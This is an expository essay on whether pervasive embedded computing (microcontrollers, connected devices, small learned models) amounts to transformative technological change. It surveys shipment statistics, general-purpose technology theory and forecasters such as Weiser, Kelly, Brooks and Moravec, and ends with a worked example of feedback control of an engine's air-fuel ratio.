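# Pervasive embedded computing and whether it amounts to transformative technological change

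## What embedded computing is and what would count as transformative

Embedded computing is the use of small computers built into other products, such as cars, washing machines, thermostats, bank cards and robots, to run those products rather than to serve as general-purpose computers. These processors began to spread in the 1970s, and most of their owners never think of them as computers. Some forecasters have held that this spread is the great technological change of the age, or the way machine intelligence will reach ordinary life. Sceptics see a long run of modest improvements to existing machines. The two camps often mean different things by "smart" and "transformative", so both terms need to be defined first.

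### Processor, network and learned model

*Memory and Foundry continue to lead Growth in 2025* (2025), a note from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, describes embedded processors as chips for dedicated tasks in constrained settings, with little outside support and little user interface. The chip in an electronic door lock, which costs about a dollar, fits every part of this description. It reads the keys that someone presses, compares the digits with a stored code and, if they match, switches on a small motor that draws back the bolt.

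The chip in the lock is most likely a microcontroller, the most common kind of embedded computer, which combines a processor, memory and connections to sensors and motors on one cheap piece of silicon. A typical microcontroller has about 128 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of storage, according to the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). A smartphone has gigabytes of each. If the microcontroller runs on a small battery, it can use only milliwatts or even microwatts of power.

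Suppose the owner now connects the lock to the home network so they can open it from a phone and see who came in. The lock becomes part of the Internet of Things, the industry's name for devices with sensors or motors that send and receive data over a network. It still does the same job at the door, but the connection adds remote control and a stream of data, and gives a distant stranger a chance to break in.

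A more expensive lock has a camera and opens when it recognises the face of someone in the household. It runs a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs to chipmakers, and its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) includes such locks among the new uses for those designs. A lock can recognise faces without a network connection, but a connected lock might instead send its pictures to a model in a distant data centre and run no model itself.

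The phrase "smart device" can mean a device that contains a processor, one that is connected to a network or one that runs a learned model. These are different things, and there are far more of some than of others.

### How many there are

Market-research firms count microcontrollers by the year of sale. IC Insights put worldwide shipments at 30.9 billion in 2021, a record at the time, and forecast 35.8 billion for 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022). The forecast calls for some caution. I-Connect007's *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015) reports that IC Insights expected 31.6 billion in 2016, a level shipments still had not reached in 2021.

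The research firm Omdia estimated 2025 microcontroller revenue at about $22.1 billion, according to heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01 for that year. Dividing revenue by price gives roughly 22 billion chips, though the two firms may define the market differently. The count also depends heavily on whether it includes card chips. IC Insights' totals include the very cheap microcontrollers in bank cards and other smartcards, which multiplied after 2014 while the average price fell. The total is therefore uncertain, at about 20 to 36 billion a year, or roughly three or four new microcontrollers a year for every person alive.

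Arm says its customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips based on its designs, and Converge Digest reports 31 billion in the year to March 2025 alone. These larger totals include chips in phones and supercomputers as well as sensors. They also overlap with the microcontroller counts, so adding them together would count some chips twice.

Analysts measure connected devices by the number in use. The market-research firm IoT Analytics (2026) put that number at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, up 13% in a year, with 45% of the connections in businesses. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026) gives 21 billion, with 5 billion devices sold during the year and almost 60% of those in use held by consumers.

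The two firms agree on a total of about 21 billion devices, but that total depends on what is counted, and they disagree about its parts. IoT Analytics' *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) excludes phones, computers, tablets and simple one-way tags, and where many wired sensors feed one gateway, it counts only the gateway. The gateway rule excluded 23.4 billion wired devices in 2023, including smoke detectors, security cameras and factory instruments. Counting them would have more than doubled that year's total of 16.6 billion. IoT Analytics estimates that 22% of connected devices, or about 4.6 billion, use the mobile phone network, a figure reprinted in IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). Transforma Insights puts the same group at 2.4 billion. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, counted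 little more than 4 billion connections of all kinds for the consultancy Analysys Mason. Twenty-one billion is therefore a reasonable convention but a poor basis for fine comparisons (the discussion of appliances and meters covers forecasters' past record with such totals).

Most spending on microcontrollers goes to chips for unconnected products. Of the $23.2 billion spent in 2024, IoT Analytics (2025) attributed $5.1 billion, or 22%, to microcontrollers for connected devices. The share by number of chips could be different, but the typical embedded computer still works without a network connection.

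Learned models are rarer still. IoT Analytics estimated that fewer than 1% of connected devices at the end of 2025 (at most about 210 million) contained a dedicated AI accelerator, a circuit built to run learned models quickly. That figure understates how widespread learned models are, because an ordinary microcontroller can run a small one without special hardware. The survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* cites software that fits a neural network into as little as 16 kilobytes of memory. Typical uses are modest, such as the wake-word detection and security monitoring that Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) includes among its examples. Yole Group expects at least 10% of microcontrollers to have some AI capability by 2028, according to DQIndia's *MCUs enter new growth cycle as market targets US$34 billion in 2030*. That forecast is for capable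 chips, many of which will never run a model.

### General-purpose technologies

All these totals measure how widespread embedded computing is, but a technology can be widespread without transforming the economy, as door keys are. To identify the inventions that do transform economies, economists settled on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions.

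Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea of a general purpose technology its standard form in 1995. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) quotes the core of their definition as "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors", together with "technological dynamism". Richard Lipsey and colleagues offered a second definition in 2005: the technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually comes to be widely used, to have many uses and to have many spillover effects. Wide use and many uses are separate conditions, since a door key is widely used but does not have many uses. Under Lipsey's definition, a technology can also look unimpressive for decades before it qualifies.

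Most of a technology's transformative effect comes from the further inventions it makes possible. Cheap microchips made video games possible, as Klinger and colleagues recount. Video games created demand for graphics processors, which engineers in other fields then used for heavy parallel calculation. Electric power followed the same process more slowly. American factories saw little benefit from it until their owners rearranged the floor around small electric motors, decades after electricity arrived. Such delays are partly a coordination problem, because firms that might adopt the technology wait for skills, standards and complementary products whose suppliers are themselves waiting for adopters.

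Klinger and colleagues list the microprocessor as a general-purpose technology, alongside the steam engine and the electric motor. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists computers and the Internet. These lists offer only limited support for calling embedded computing transformative, because "microprocessor" and "computer" cover office machines and data centres as well as chips in devices such as locks. Office machines and data centres may have produced most of the economic effect. Separating the contributions requires growth accounting, the method economists use to divide growth among its causes.

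### Three levels of transformation

The word "transformative" had a very high threshold when it entered the debate about AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as potential future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition concerns only effects, so the AI need not think like a person or be a single system.

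Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the meaning of "comparable" was still unclear and that other writers were using "transformative" for far smaller changes. In the history of technology, they found one feature common to every case that deserved the term, which they call practically irreversible change. Such a change has lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates or destroys something that has no functional equivalent. Electricity clearly qualifies, because trying to do without it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life.

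Besides irreversibility, they consider breadth, which is how many aspects of life and society change, and extremity, which is how large the change is for its time. Nuclear weapons permanently altered relations between great powers but left most of daily life alone, so their effect was narrow. Electricity changed nearly everything people do, but in their view it did not by itself change long-run measures of human welfare as sharply as the industrial revolution did. They derive three levels from these comparisons.

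| Level | What changes, practically irreversibly | Historical analogue | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector | Nuclear weapons, in warfare | A sector whose working nobody could now restore to its earlier form |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Changes across many sectors, with a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator |
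| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with changes extreme enough to alter the main measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | A visible break in long-run series such as output or health |

Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the bottom row. People often argue at cross purposes because one says that embedded computing meets the definition in the middle row, while another denies that it meets the one in the bottom row.

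Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote about AI, which most embedded computers don't use, but they based their levels on steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons, so the levels apply to any technology. They defined the levels by potential because nobody can say in advance how an AI system will affect society. Embedded computers have been in use for half a century, so we can examine the effects they have actually had.

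The requirement that a transformative change have no functional equivalent is stricter than it first appears. A modern lock or car will not work without its chip, but that shows only that the product depends on a component, since a brass key can still secure a door. Embedded computing counts as transformative in a domain only if it lets people do something, or live in some way, that the older machinery could not have supported at a bearable cost.

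The scheme also has no row for a technology that reaches every sector but changes each only slightly, and embedded computing may be one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that breadth and extremity often go together, and for practical reasons they consider only cases where they do. Breadth in their scheme means breadth of *change*, so the number of microcontrollers in use cannot establish it. Many small gains could still add up, and the productivity indicator in the middle row is the natural place to look for the total. Pointing out that a better door lock is trivial therefore doesn't settle the question. The same test applies to general AI, which would qualify through its effects and not through the number of examinations it can pass.

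### Narrow and general capability

Narrow capability is competence at tasks fixed when the system was designed. General capability is competence across most kinds of intellectual task, including ones the system was not specifically built for. On a scale between the two, the keypad lock is near the narrow end because it only makes one comparison. The lock with the camera is a little further along, because it can admit a new lodger whose face no engineer saw, but it can do nothing with a spoken question or a parcel. A large language model is much nearer the general end, because after training on text it can translate, write programs and answer questions about law on request. A system's position depends on how many tasks it can do, how different they are, and whether someone must redesign it before it can take on a new one.

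A general-purpose technology need not have a general capability. Electricity, for example, is a general-purpose technology but has no competence at anything. A blank microcontroller is general in a similar way because an engineer can program the same chip to run a lock or a toaster, but the finished product has a narrow capability. Embedded computing as a whole can therefore be as general in its uses as electricity while each device remains narrow.

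Whether that distinction affects the outcome is disputed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that radical transformation could come from AI that performs most economically relevant tasks, either as a single human-level intelligence or as many separate services that together cover those tasks. They add that there is no agreed historical case of one technology producing change on that scale alone, and that clusters of technologies seem to have been responsible. This supports the idea that many narrow devices could together produce such change. Yet they also observe that a single critical technology seems to have started each revolution, with plant domestication starting the agricultural and steam power the industrial, which leaves room for the opposite view.

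Two questions follow, and they need different evidence. The first is which of the three levels embedded computing has reached so far. This can be answered, at least roughly, from the record of cars, household devices, robots and national productivity. The second is whether many narrow devices can have the same kind of effects as general intelligence, or whether competence at tasks nobody planned for brings about changes that no collection of fixed-purpose machines could match. A technology might be at the middle level today and still have no route to the top one.

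## The argument that small computers everywhere change the world

People who claim that small computers everywhere will change the world disagree about what will cause the change. Mark Weiser credited computers so easy to use that nobody notices them. David Tennenhouse pointed to the number of processors in contact with the physical world, and Kevin Kelly to small amounts of intelligence in ordinary things. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world would change gradually before any general machine intelligence arrived. Some of these claims have little to do with simple devices such as the microcontroller in a door lock, and evidence for one claim often does not support the others.

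### Computers that nobody notices

Weiser (1991), a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, began *The Computer for the 21st Century* with the idea that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". His first example was writing. People read a street sign without noticing that they are doing so, which leaves them free to think about where they are going. Using a personal computer, by contrast, still took a person's full attention and a good deal of jargon, even though manufacturers had sold more than 50 million of them by 1991.

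His second example was the electric motor. A typical factory around 1900 had a single engine, which drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Small, cheap motors first gave each machine its own power source, and later let engineers put many motors into one machine. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that push or pull a rod) in the shop manual of an ordinary car. A driver who locks the doors or wipes the windscreen has no reason to think about any of them.

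Weiser expected computers to go the same way. His laboratory built prototypes in three sizes, comparable to a sticky note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard, and he expected a room to hold hundreds of them. The smallest could work as a badge that signalled its position to receivers around the building. With little more than this information, doors opened only for the right people and telephone calls went to whichever room the recipient was in. The system could also write people's diaries by inferring that several people who spent time in the same room were probably in a meeting, and that the files on the room's display were probably its subject. Weiser concluded that none of this needed a "revolution in artificial intelligence", only computers in the right places. Each device can do only a few things, and the value comes from many of them sharing simple facts, such as who is where.

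The badges support Weiser's argument better than the claim that profound technologies disappear from notice. Even if that claim is true, invisibility does not show that a technology is profound, because zips and door hinges also go unnoticed. In the history of the motor, the large gains came when owners rearranged their factories around small motors, as described earlier, while putting 22 motors into a car mostly made it more convenient. Much of embedded computing looks more like the car than the factory, though Weiser's comparison does not settle the question.

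Weiser himself conceded that ubiquitous computing, his name for the idea, would enable "nothing fundamentally new", but he wrote that it would make everything faster and easier. Desktop publishing did nothing that computer typesetting had not done since the mid-1960s, yet its ease of use made an enormous difference. Greater ease can still meet the standard set out earlier if it makes a new way of living practical, so the concession does not necessarily defeat his claim. The evidence then has to show people living differently. A door that opens for a badge is weak evidence of this, because the badge mostly replaces a key.

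His warning about privacy meets the standard more easily. He thought that hundreds of linked computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could make past totalitarianism look like anarchy. No secret police force could have afforded to post a watcher in every room, so surveillance on that scale would be unprecedented.

Weiser expected ubiquitous computing to become the main way of using computers within twenty years. By 2011 people mostly used personal computers and smartphones, which hold the user's attention on one screen. Weiser had called a pad that people must carry from place to place a failure. Enormous numbers of chips did disappear into ordinary objects, but people still used computers mainly through screens.

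### Where the processors are

Tennenhouse, a former director of the Information Technology Office at DARPA, the US defence research agency, thought that few researchers had followed Weiser beyond the office and the screen. In *Proactive Computing* (2000), he urged them to look at where the processors were going. He expected manufacturers to ship more than eight billion that year, with only about 150 million (2%) going into laptops, desktops and servers, 12% into vehicles, 6% into robots and 80% into other embedded uses. Most of the chips were simple, according to his figures by type.

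| Type of processor | Projected shipments in 2000 (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit microcontrollers | 1,680 | 20% |
| 8-bit microcontrollers | 4,770 | 58% |
| 16-bit microcontrollers | 764 | 9% |
| 32-bit microcontrollers | 43 | 0.5% |
| Digital signal processors (for sound, radio and similar data) | 600 | 7% |
| Other embedded microprocessors | 281 | 3% |
| Microprocessors in interactive computers and servers | 150 | 2% |

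Nearly four in five of the processors were 4-bit or 8-bit microcontrollers. The number of bits is roughly how much information a chip handles in one step, and four bits can represent only 16 values.

The share for robots is hard to accept as a count, because six per cent of eight billion is about 480 million chips in one year. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the number of commercial mobile robots in use worldwide at about 10,000 in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Including factory arms would raise that figure, but each robot would still need an implausible number of chips. The heading of Tennenhouse's chart is in the future tense, so the percentages may be a forecast, or he may have used "robot" very broadly.

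Tennenhouse argued that researchers should focus on embedded processors because they outnumbered other processors and were growing faster in number. They would also become the main source of data, since sensors and motors connect them directly to the physical world. They could act faster than people, too. Anti-lock brakes, which he cited as an early success, respond too quickly for a driver to approve each correction. People would therefore have to move "above the loop", supervising the machines and setting policy.

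This is a reasonable case for a research programme. It is much weaker evidence that eight billion chips had already changed the world, and most of the article does not use it that way. Tennenhouse called the embedded processors of his day "extremely primitive" by the standards of interactive computers. Most had no network connection, so their data stayed where it was, and engineers often could not change a chip's program after installing it. But he ended by claiming that computer science had addressed "only about 2% of the world's computing requirements". That claim gives every processor equal weight, so the 4-bit chip in a rice cooker counts as much as a server that handles a bank's accounts.

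The trade press of the time repeated the same statistic but also gave reasons to distrust it. MicroDesign Resources (2000) gave the same 2% figure and added that embedded processors had long been a low-margin business. Steve Leibson, editor of the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, told eWeek's *The Embedded Revolution* that embedded chips made up more than 90% of processors sold but only about half of chip revenue. On those figures, the average embedded processor brought in at most a ninth as much revenue as the average processor of any other kind. Turley (2002), in *Embedded Processors, Part One*, joked that Intel's Pentium had almost no market share, just as nearly all life on earth is insects and mammals make up only 0.03% of species. The comparison also weakens the statistic, because humans are one of those mammal species and have affected the planet far out of proportion to their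 share of the species count.

Revenue is no better a measure of effect, because a one-dollar chip in a brake may save a life. Case suggested in *Embedded Processors* that the microprocessor had arguably made its biggest impact on society through embedded uses rather than the personal computer. His reasons were that embedded chips had a five-year head start and that most homes and offices held at least ten times as many of them. But neither a head start nor a larger count measures impact. That would require comparing the same machine with and without its chip and finding out how the difference affected the people who used it.

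Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, better explained how unimpressive devices might have large consequences. His *Sensors* (1997) describes cheap microprocessors as the defining technology of the 1980s and cheap lasers, which made optical fibre and compact discs practical, as that of the 1990s. Cheap sensors would come next and let machines sense the physical world and act on it. He asked readers to think in "orders of impact". The car first replaced the carriage, then caused traffic jams, then led to the spread of suburbs, and finally produced vast urban regions that nobody had expected in 1900. He expected sensors to bring more efficient heating and cooling first, then highly automated factories, and later mass-produced goods customised for each buyer. Eventually, computation would replace material. For example, a bridge truss that sensed its load and adjusted its parts could be as strong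 as a much heavier one.

Saffo's scheme is a fair reply to anyone who judges embedded computing only by its first effects, but it gives no way to predict which technologies will have later ones. We know the car's later effects in hindsight, and they followed from a large direct effect, since cars let people live much further from work.

### Adding intelligence as factories added electricity

Kelly, a writer at *Wired*, was realistic about embedded chips early on. In *Embrace the Swarm* (1998) he counted six billion processors outside computers and called them "dumb chips, with limited ambitions". The chip in a car's brakes, for example, does not have to run a spreadsheet. He expected that putting a little intelligence into every object would at first produce "a billion dimwitted artifacts", and that explosive growth would come only once people had connected them.

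Eleven years later, Kelly (2009) made a much stronger claim in *A New Kind of Mind*. He held that adding a very small amount of "real intelligence" to an existing process would lift its effectiveness "to another level", and he expected the result to be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. The disruption would come less from attempts to cure cancer than from intelligence in vending machines, shoes, tax returns and cars. He thought it mattered more that the intelligence was widespread than that it was clever.

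Kelly was describing a mind that "learns and improves itself", though his description also sounds like embedded computing. The controller in a washing machine does neither, and runs the same program for as long as the machine is used. He expected the intelligence to run on the web rather than inside the object, and to learn from everyone who used it. Any device that connected to it would share what it had learned. He thought a mind cut off from the network would be handicapped.

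His 2014 article for *Wired* kept this picture. A passage reprinted in *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014) predicts that people will "cognitize" everything they once electrified, and gives the recipe for a new company as "Take X and add AI". Another passage, in Afflictor's *Oh, We’re Really Making An AI*, compares the coming AI to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing from data centres, and calls it "industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". In this scheme the chip in the object is closer to a wall socket than to a motor. Kelly's forecast is therefore about learned models that devices reach over a network, and fifty years of microcontrollers can neither confirm nor refute it. (He also doubts that even human intelligence is truly general, as Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, explains.)

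People still compare ordinary embedded chips to electricity, but the comparison has a weakness. Electricity supplies power, which is useful wherever people would otherwise use muscle or steam. An electric washing machine took over the hard physical work of rubbing and wringing clothes. When a microcontroller was later added to the same machine, it replaced a mechanical timer that already worked tolerably well. Computing supplies decisions, and the value of a better decision depends on how bad the old one was and on what the machine can do about it. A car engine may gain a great deal from better control, while a vending machine gains very little. The comparison with electricity therefore needs evidence, for each product, of what the added computing does.

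Small computers can be in place for decades without changing much, as factories show. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks describes the programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs most automated production lines. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace electromagnetic switches called relays, and engineers still program it as if it were a network of 24-volt relays. In most factories, changing the order of operations takes consultants weeks, and then teams have to rewire the hardware. One large maker of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

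Factories have used chips to imitate relays for half a century. An optimist could argue that factories were slow to reorganise around electricity too, and have yet to reorganise around embedded computers. This is possible, but the half century of imitation is at least as good evidence that many factories already had the control they needed.

### Gradual change before general intelligence

Brooks gave the opening keynote, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", at the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human machines. The conference drew about 1,000 people to San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007, according to *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007). Several people who heard the talk wrote reports on it.

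In *The Panasonic Professor*, the blogger goatchurch (2007) quotes Brooks's complaint that Hollywood imagines the future by taking the world exactly as it is, "and then we add one thing". Brooks said that the world would already have changed a great deal when artificial general intelligence arrived, and he pointed out that he had said "when" and not "if". He also asked the audience to imagine the Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons in 1783. In Corwin's (2007) account, *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, the point was that those spectators had no basis for worrying about aircraft noise or crowded skies.

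The reports suggest that Brooks expected most of the change to come from robots and implants. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, describes a talk largely about robots, which would be needed because an ageing population would be short of workers. Goatchurch mentions home robots that look after people and brain implants developed from today's hearing implants. Corwin wrote that Brooks's idea "seemed to be" a gradual increase in the "pervasiveness of certain kinds of computing resources". That phrase comes closest to the case for embedded computing, but it is Corwin's reading of the talk.

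Brooks's other statements are more about robots and implants than about the view in Corwin's summary. He told Salon (2002) that people would start to implant these technologies in their bodies and "drift in the robotic direction" while robots grew more intelligent. In his essay in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he predicted that machines would become smarter with each generation, but that none would have recognisably human-like intelligence before 2030. Neither source gives a large role to dollar chips in appliances.

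It is also safe to predict that the world will have changed before general intelligence arrives, since any few decades bring plenty of change. This would be true even if embedded computers contributed almost nothing. Brooks made a bolder claim in 2017, that people would not be surprised by very intelligent machines because they would already have long experience of less intelligent ones. His argument depends on the early machines resembling the later ones. A family that has owned a robot vacuum cleaner for ten years has learned very little about large language models, which were developed by training on text in data centres and not by gradually improving household robots.

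In the same talk, according to Lamis, Brooks projected that the storage of a $400 iPod would keep doubling every year, until by 2013 it held the contents of the Library of Congress. In 2017 Brooks used the same curve as a warning. It implied 160,000 gigabytes by then, but the largest iPhone had 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold all the music, photographs and videos a reasonable person wanted. Embedded processors can reach the same point. For example, a lock that already checks a code in an instant would not benefit from a faster chip.

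### The work left to people

Moravec agreed that computers were spreading into gadgets, homes and clothes, but he doubted that this would spare people much physical work. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he argued that if pervasive computing soon automated most of people's informational needs, it would leave untouched "a vaster number of essential physical tasks". People would still do the construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

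Moravec tries to explain why the first electronic computers could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, while computers that controlled robot arms took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. He argues that arithmetic is easy for circuits but awkward for brains, whereas evolution has improved the parts of the brain that see and move over hundreds of millions of years. The human retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions, ten times a second. If software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008) estimates that the whole brain would need roughly 100 million MIPS, because it weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. He had earlier called this a "risky extrapolation", and it is risky because it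 assumes that all nervous tissue does the same amount of computing per gram.

Even so, the estimate shows why adding up processors is misleading. Suppose each of Tennenhouse's eight billion chips ran at only a tenth of one MIPS. Together they would supply 800 million MIPS, or eight human brains by Moravec's reckoning. But a robot could not use that computing to find a sock under a bed, because it is scattered among brakes, rice cookers and telephones that have no common task. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge listed a network of embedded processors as a possible route to superhuman intelligence, but such a network would have to work as a whole.

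Moravec's objection is a serious problem for Weiser, whose devices mostly give people information. It is less serious for Tennenhouse, because the chips that control anti-lock brakes affect the physical world directly. But such chips improve machines that already do a physical job, rather than supplying machines for jobs that people still do by hand. A processor can choose a better wash cycle, but someone still has to gather, load and fold the laundry.

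Moravec thought that robots could take over such work without human-level intelligence. He believed that computing power comparable to a guppy's brain would let them find their way reliably through unfamiliar buildings. In 2000 he suggested that "universal robots", able to do almost any simple chore with a lizard's level of intelligence, might arrive by 2010. By 2008 he had raised his estimate of the computing power they would need from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS but still gave 2010 as the date, which passed without their arrival.

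The commercial robots he knew had failed for the more ordinary reason that they were unreliable. Customers wanted a machine that would run for six months without trouble, and they rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Some robots did run for years without a fault, but only on prearranged routes, where engineers had corrected the most common failures first and then the rarer ones. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could still disrupt them. Machines built for narrow tasks could take over physical work where someone had arranged the surroundings to suit them, but most homes and building sites are not arranged that way.

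## How a cheap processor improves a machine

An embedded computer improves a machine mostly through feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring the machine's output, comparing it with a target and correcting the machine. The idea is much older than the microchip. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes the inlet valve at the right level. A processor can apply the same idea far more precisely, and to quantities that no float or spring could respond to.

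### Measuring and correcting

In cruise control, for example, a processor adjusts the throttle to hold a car at the speed the driver has set. A sensor produces pulses as the wheels turn, and the processor counts them to find the car's speed. The program subtracts this from the set speed to get what engineers call the error, then uses the error to calculate a new throttle position. A small motor moves the throttle, and the process repeats a fraction of a second later. The program doesn't need a map of the hills because it responds to the loss of speed when the car starts to climb.

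For the calculation, many controllers use the proportional-integral rule:

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i (e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k)$$

Here *k* counts the readings, and *e<sub>k</sub>* is the error at reading *k*, the target minus the measurement. The result, *u<sub>k</sub>*, is the correction that the program adds to the machine's normal setting. *K<sub>p</sub>* and *K<sub>i</sub>* are constants that the engineer chooses. *K<sub>p</sub>* sets how strongly the program responds to the present error, and *K<sub>i</sub>* how strongly it responds to the running total of all the errors so far. (In the continuous version of the rule an integral replaces the sum, which explains the name.)

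The running total removes an error that the proportional term would leave. For example, a car with a target of 100 km/h might climb a hill that needs the throttle 10 percentage points further open than a flat road does. If *K<sub>p</sub>* adds 5 points for each km/h of error, the proportional term alone lets the car settle at 98 km/h, because it supplies the extra 10 points only while the error is 2 km/h. The second term's running total keeps growing while the car is too slow. Once the car is back at 100 km/h, the total stops changing and supplies the 10 points by itself.

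### Holding an engine at 14.7 to 1

A petrol engine needs about 14.7 grams of air to burn one gram of fuel with nothing left over. Engineers call a mixture with more fuel than this rich and one with less fuel lean. The ratio matters because the catalytic converter removes different pollutants by opposite reactions. It adds oxygen to carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, and takes oxygen away from nitrogen oxides. NPTEL's *Emission Control for SI Engines*, an Indian university course, explains that only an engine running very close to 14.7 to 1 produces exhaust with enough of each ingredient for both reactions. Mines Paris' *Reciprocating internal combustion engines* gives the range for removing 90% of the pollutants as 0.99 to 1 times the ideal ratio, or roughly 14.55 to 14.7.

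Carburettors, which used the flow of air through a narrow passage to draw in fuel, could not reliably stay within such a band. *Engine Control* (Cook, Grizzle and Sun, 1996) attributes their disappearance to the arrival of these converters. Electronically controlled injectors replaced them, with a computer setting how much fuel each injector delivered.

The computer first estimates how much fuel the engine needs from a stored table. Before the car goes on sale, engineers run the engine on a test stand at many combinations of speed and air pressure and record how much air the cylinders take in. On the road, the program looks up the mass of air for the current conditions and divides it by 14.7 to get the mass of fuel.

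Suppose the table gives 294 milligrams of air for each cylinder, which calls for 20 milligrams of fuel, but a faulty injector delivers 5% more than the computer commands. The cylinder receives 21 milligrams, and the air-fuel ratio falls to 14.0, too rich for the converter. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust measures the ratio, and the program uses this measurement to calculate how much fuel the cylinder received. It then applies the proportional-integral rule, here with *K<sub>p</sub>* at 0.1 and *K<sub>i</sub>* at 0.5.

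| Step | Fuel commanded (mg) | Fuel delivered (mg) | Air-fuel ratio | Error: target minus delivered (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table alone | 20.00 | 21.00 | 14.00 | −1.00 |
| First correction | 19.40 | 20.37 | 14.43 | −0.37 |
| Second correction | 19.28 | 20.24 | 14.52 | −0.24 |
| Third correction | 19.17 | 20.13 | 14.61 | −0.13 |
| Fourth correction | 19.12 | 20.07 | 14.65 | −0.07 |
| Fifth correction | 19.09 | 20.04 | 14.67 | −0.04 |

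The first error is −1 milligram, so the correction is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1), or −0.6 milligrams. At the next reading the error is −0.37 and the running total is −1.37, so the correction is −0.72. The third correction brings the ratio inside the converter's band, and the command eventually settles near 19.05 milligrams. The program does this without identifying the injector as the cause, and it would correct a small mistake in the stored table the same way.

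The processor has to wait between these corrections for the exhaust gas to travel down the pipe to the sensor, and a faster chip would not shorten that trip. The gas typically takes 20 to 500 milliseconds, according to *LPV Delay-Dependent Sampled-Data Output-Feedback Control of Fueling in Spark Ignition Engines* (Tasoujian, Grigoriadis and Franchek, 2021). In the paper's simplified model of a six-cylinder Ford engine, the total delay in seconds is 180 divided by the engine speed in revolutions per minute, which comes to 0.2 seconds at 900 revolutions and 0.06 at 3,000. The five corrections would therefore take about a second in an idling engine. If the program applied the rule three times before the first change reached the sensor, it would count the same error three times and cut the fuel by 1.6 milligrams, and the ratio would swing to 15.2, well on the lean side.

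The stored table therefore matters most when the driver suddenly presses the pedal, or when the engine has just started and the sensor is still too cold to work. Under heavy load the computer runs the engine richer than the target, which prevents the fuel from igniting too early and keeps the converter from overheating.

Many cars have used a cruder sensor than the one in the example. According to *Automotive Powertrain Control*, a survey by Cook, Sun and colleagues (2006), the most common type at the time still worked like a switch, showing whether the mixture was rich or lean but not by how much. A controller with such a sensor can reduce the fuel in small steps until the switch flips and then increase it again, so the ratio wavers around the target. The survey also describes a program that stores its corrections by engine temperature and reuses them at the next cold start, so the first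 guess can improve as the engine ages.

Purely mechanical systems tended to get worse with age. Croll (2010), in *Computers and the Conservation of Energy*, a report on the technology of around 1980, describes ignition and carburettor parts that gradually wore out of adjustment. Owners rarely had the engine retuned at once, so it ran below its best for some time. Part of the computer's advantage was that it constantly made small adjustments, which no mechanic could do.

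### What the processor replaces and what it costs

Early motorists timed the spark themselves with a lever on the steering wheel. Drivers who left it in the wrong position while hand-cranking a Model T Ford could break an arm. Carmakers later used spinning weights and vacuum-driven linkages to adjust the timing, and a cam to open the electrical contacts. A modern engine computer reads the position of the crankshaft, calculates the right moment and switches the current electronically. As Cook and colleagues note, the first digital systems merely imitated the mechanical parts they replaced, much as factory controllers imitated relays. Croll describes a prototype microprocessor that plugged into British Leyland's heavy vehicles in place of the relays that controlled the gearbox.

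Each cam takes metal, machining and assembly, and changing the timing pattern means making a different cam. Software stores the pattern as numbers, which can be changed without making a new part and copied into another million cars at almost no cost. One Land Rover engine computer of the early 1990s had room for five fuel tables in a single memory chip, so the same hardware could serve several national markets.

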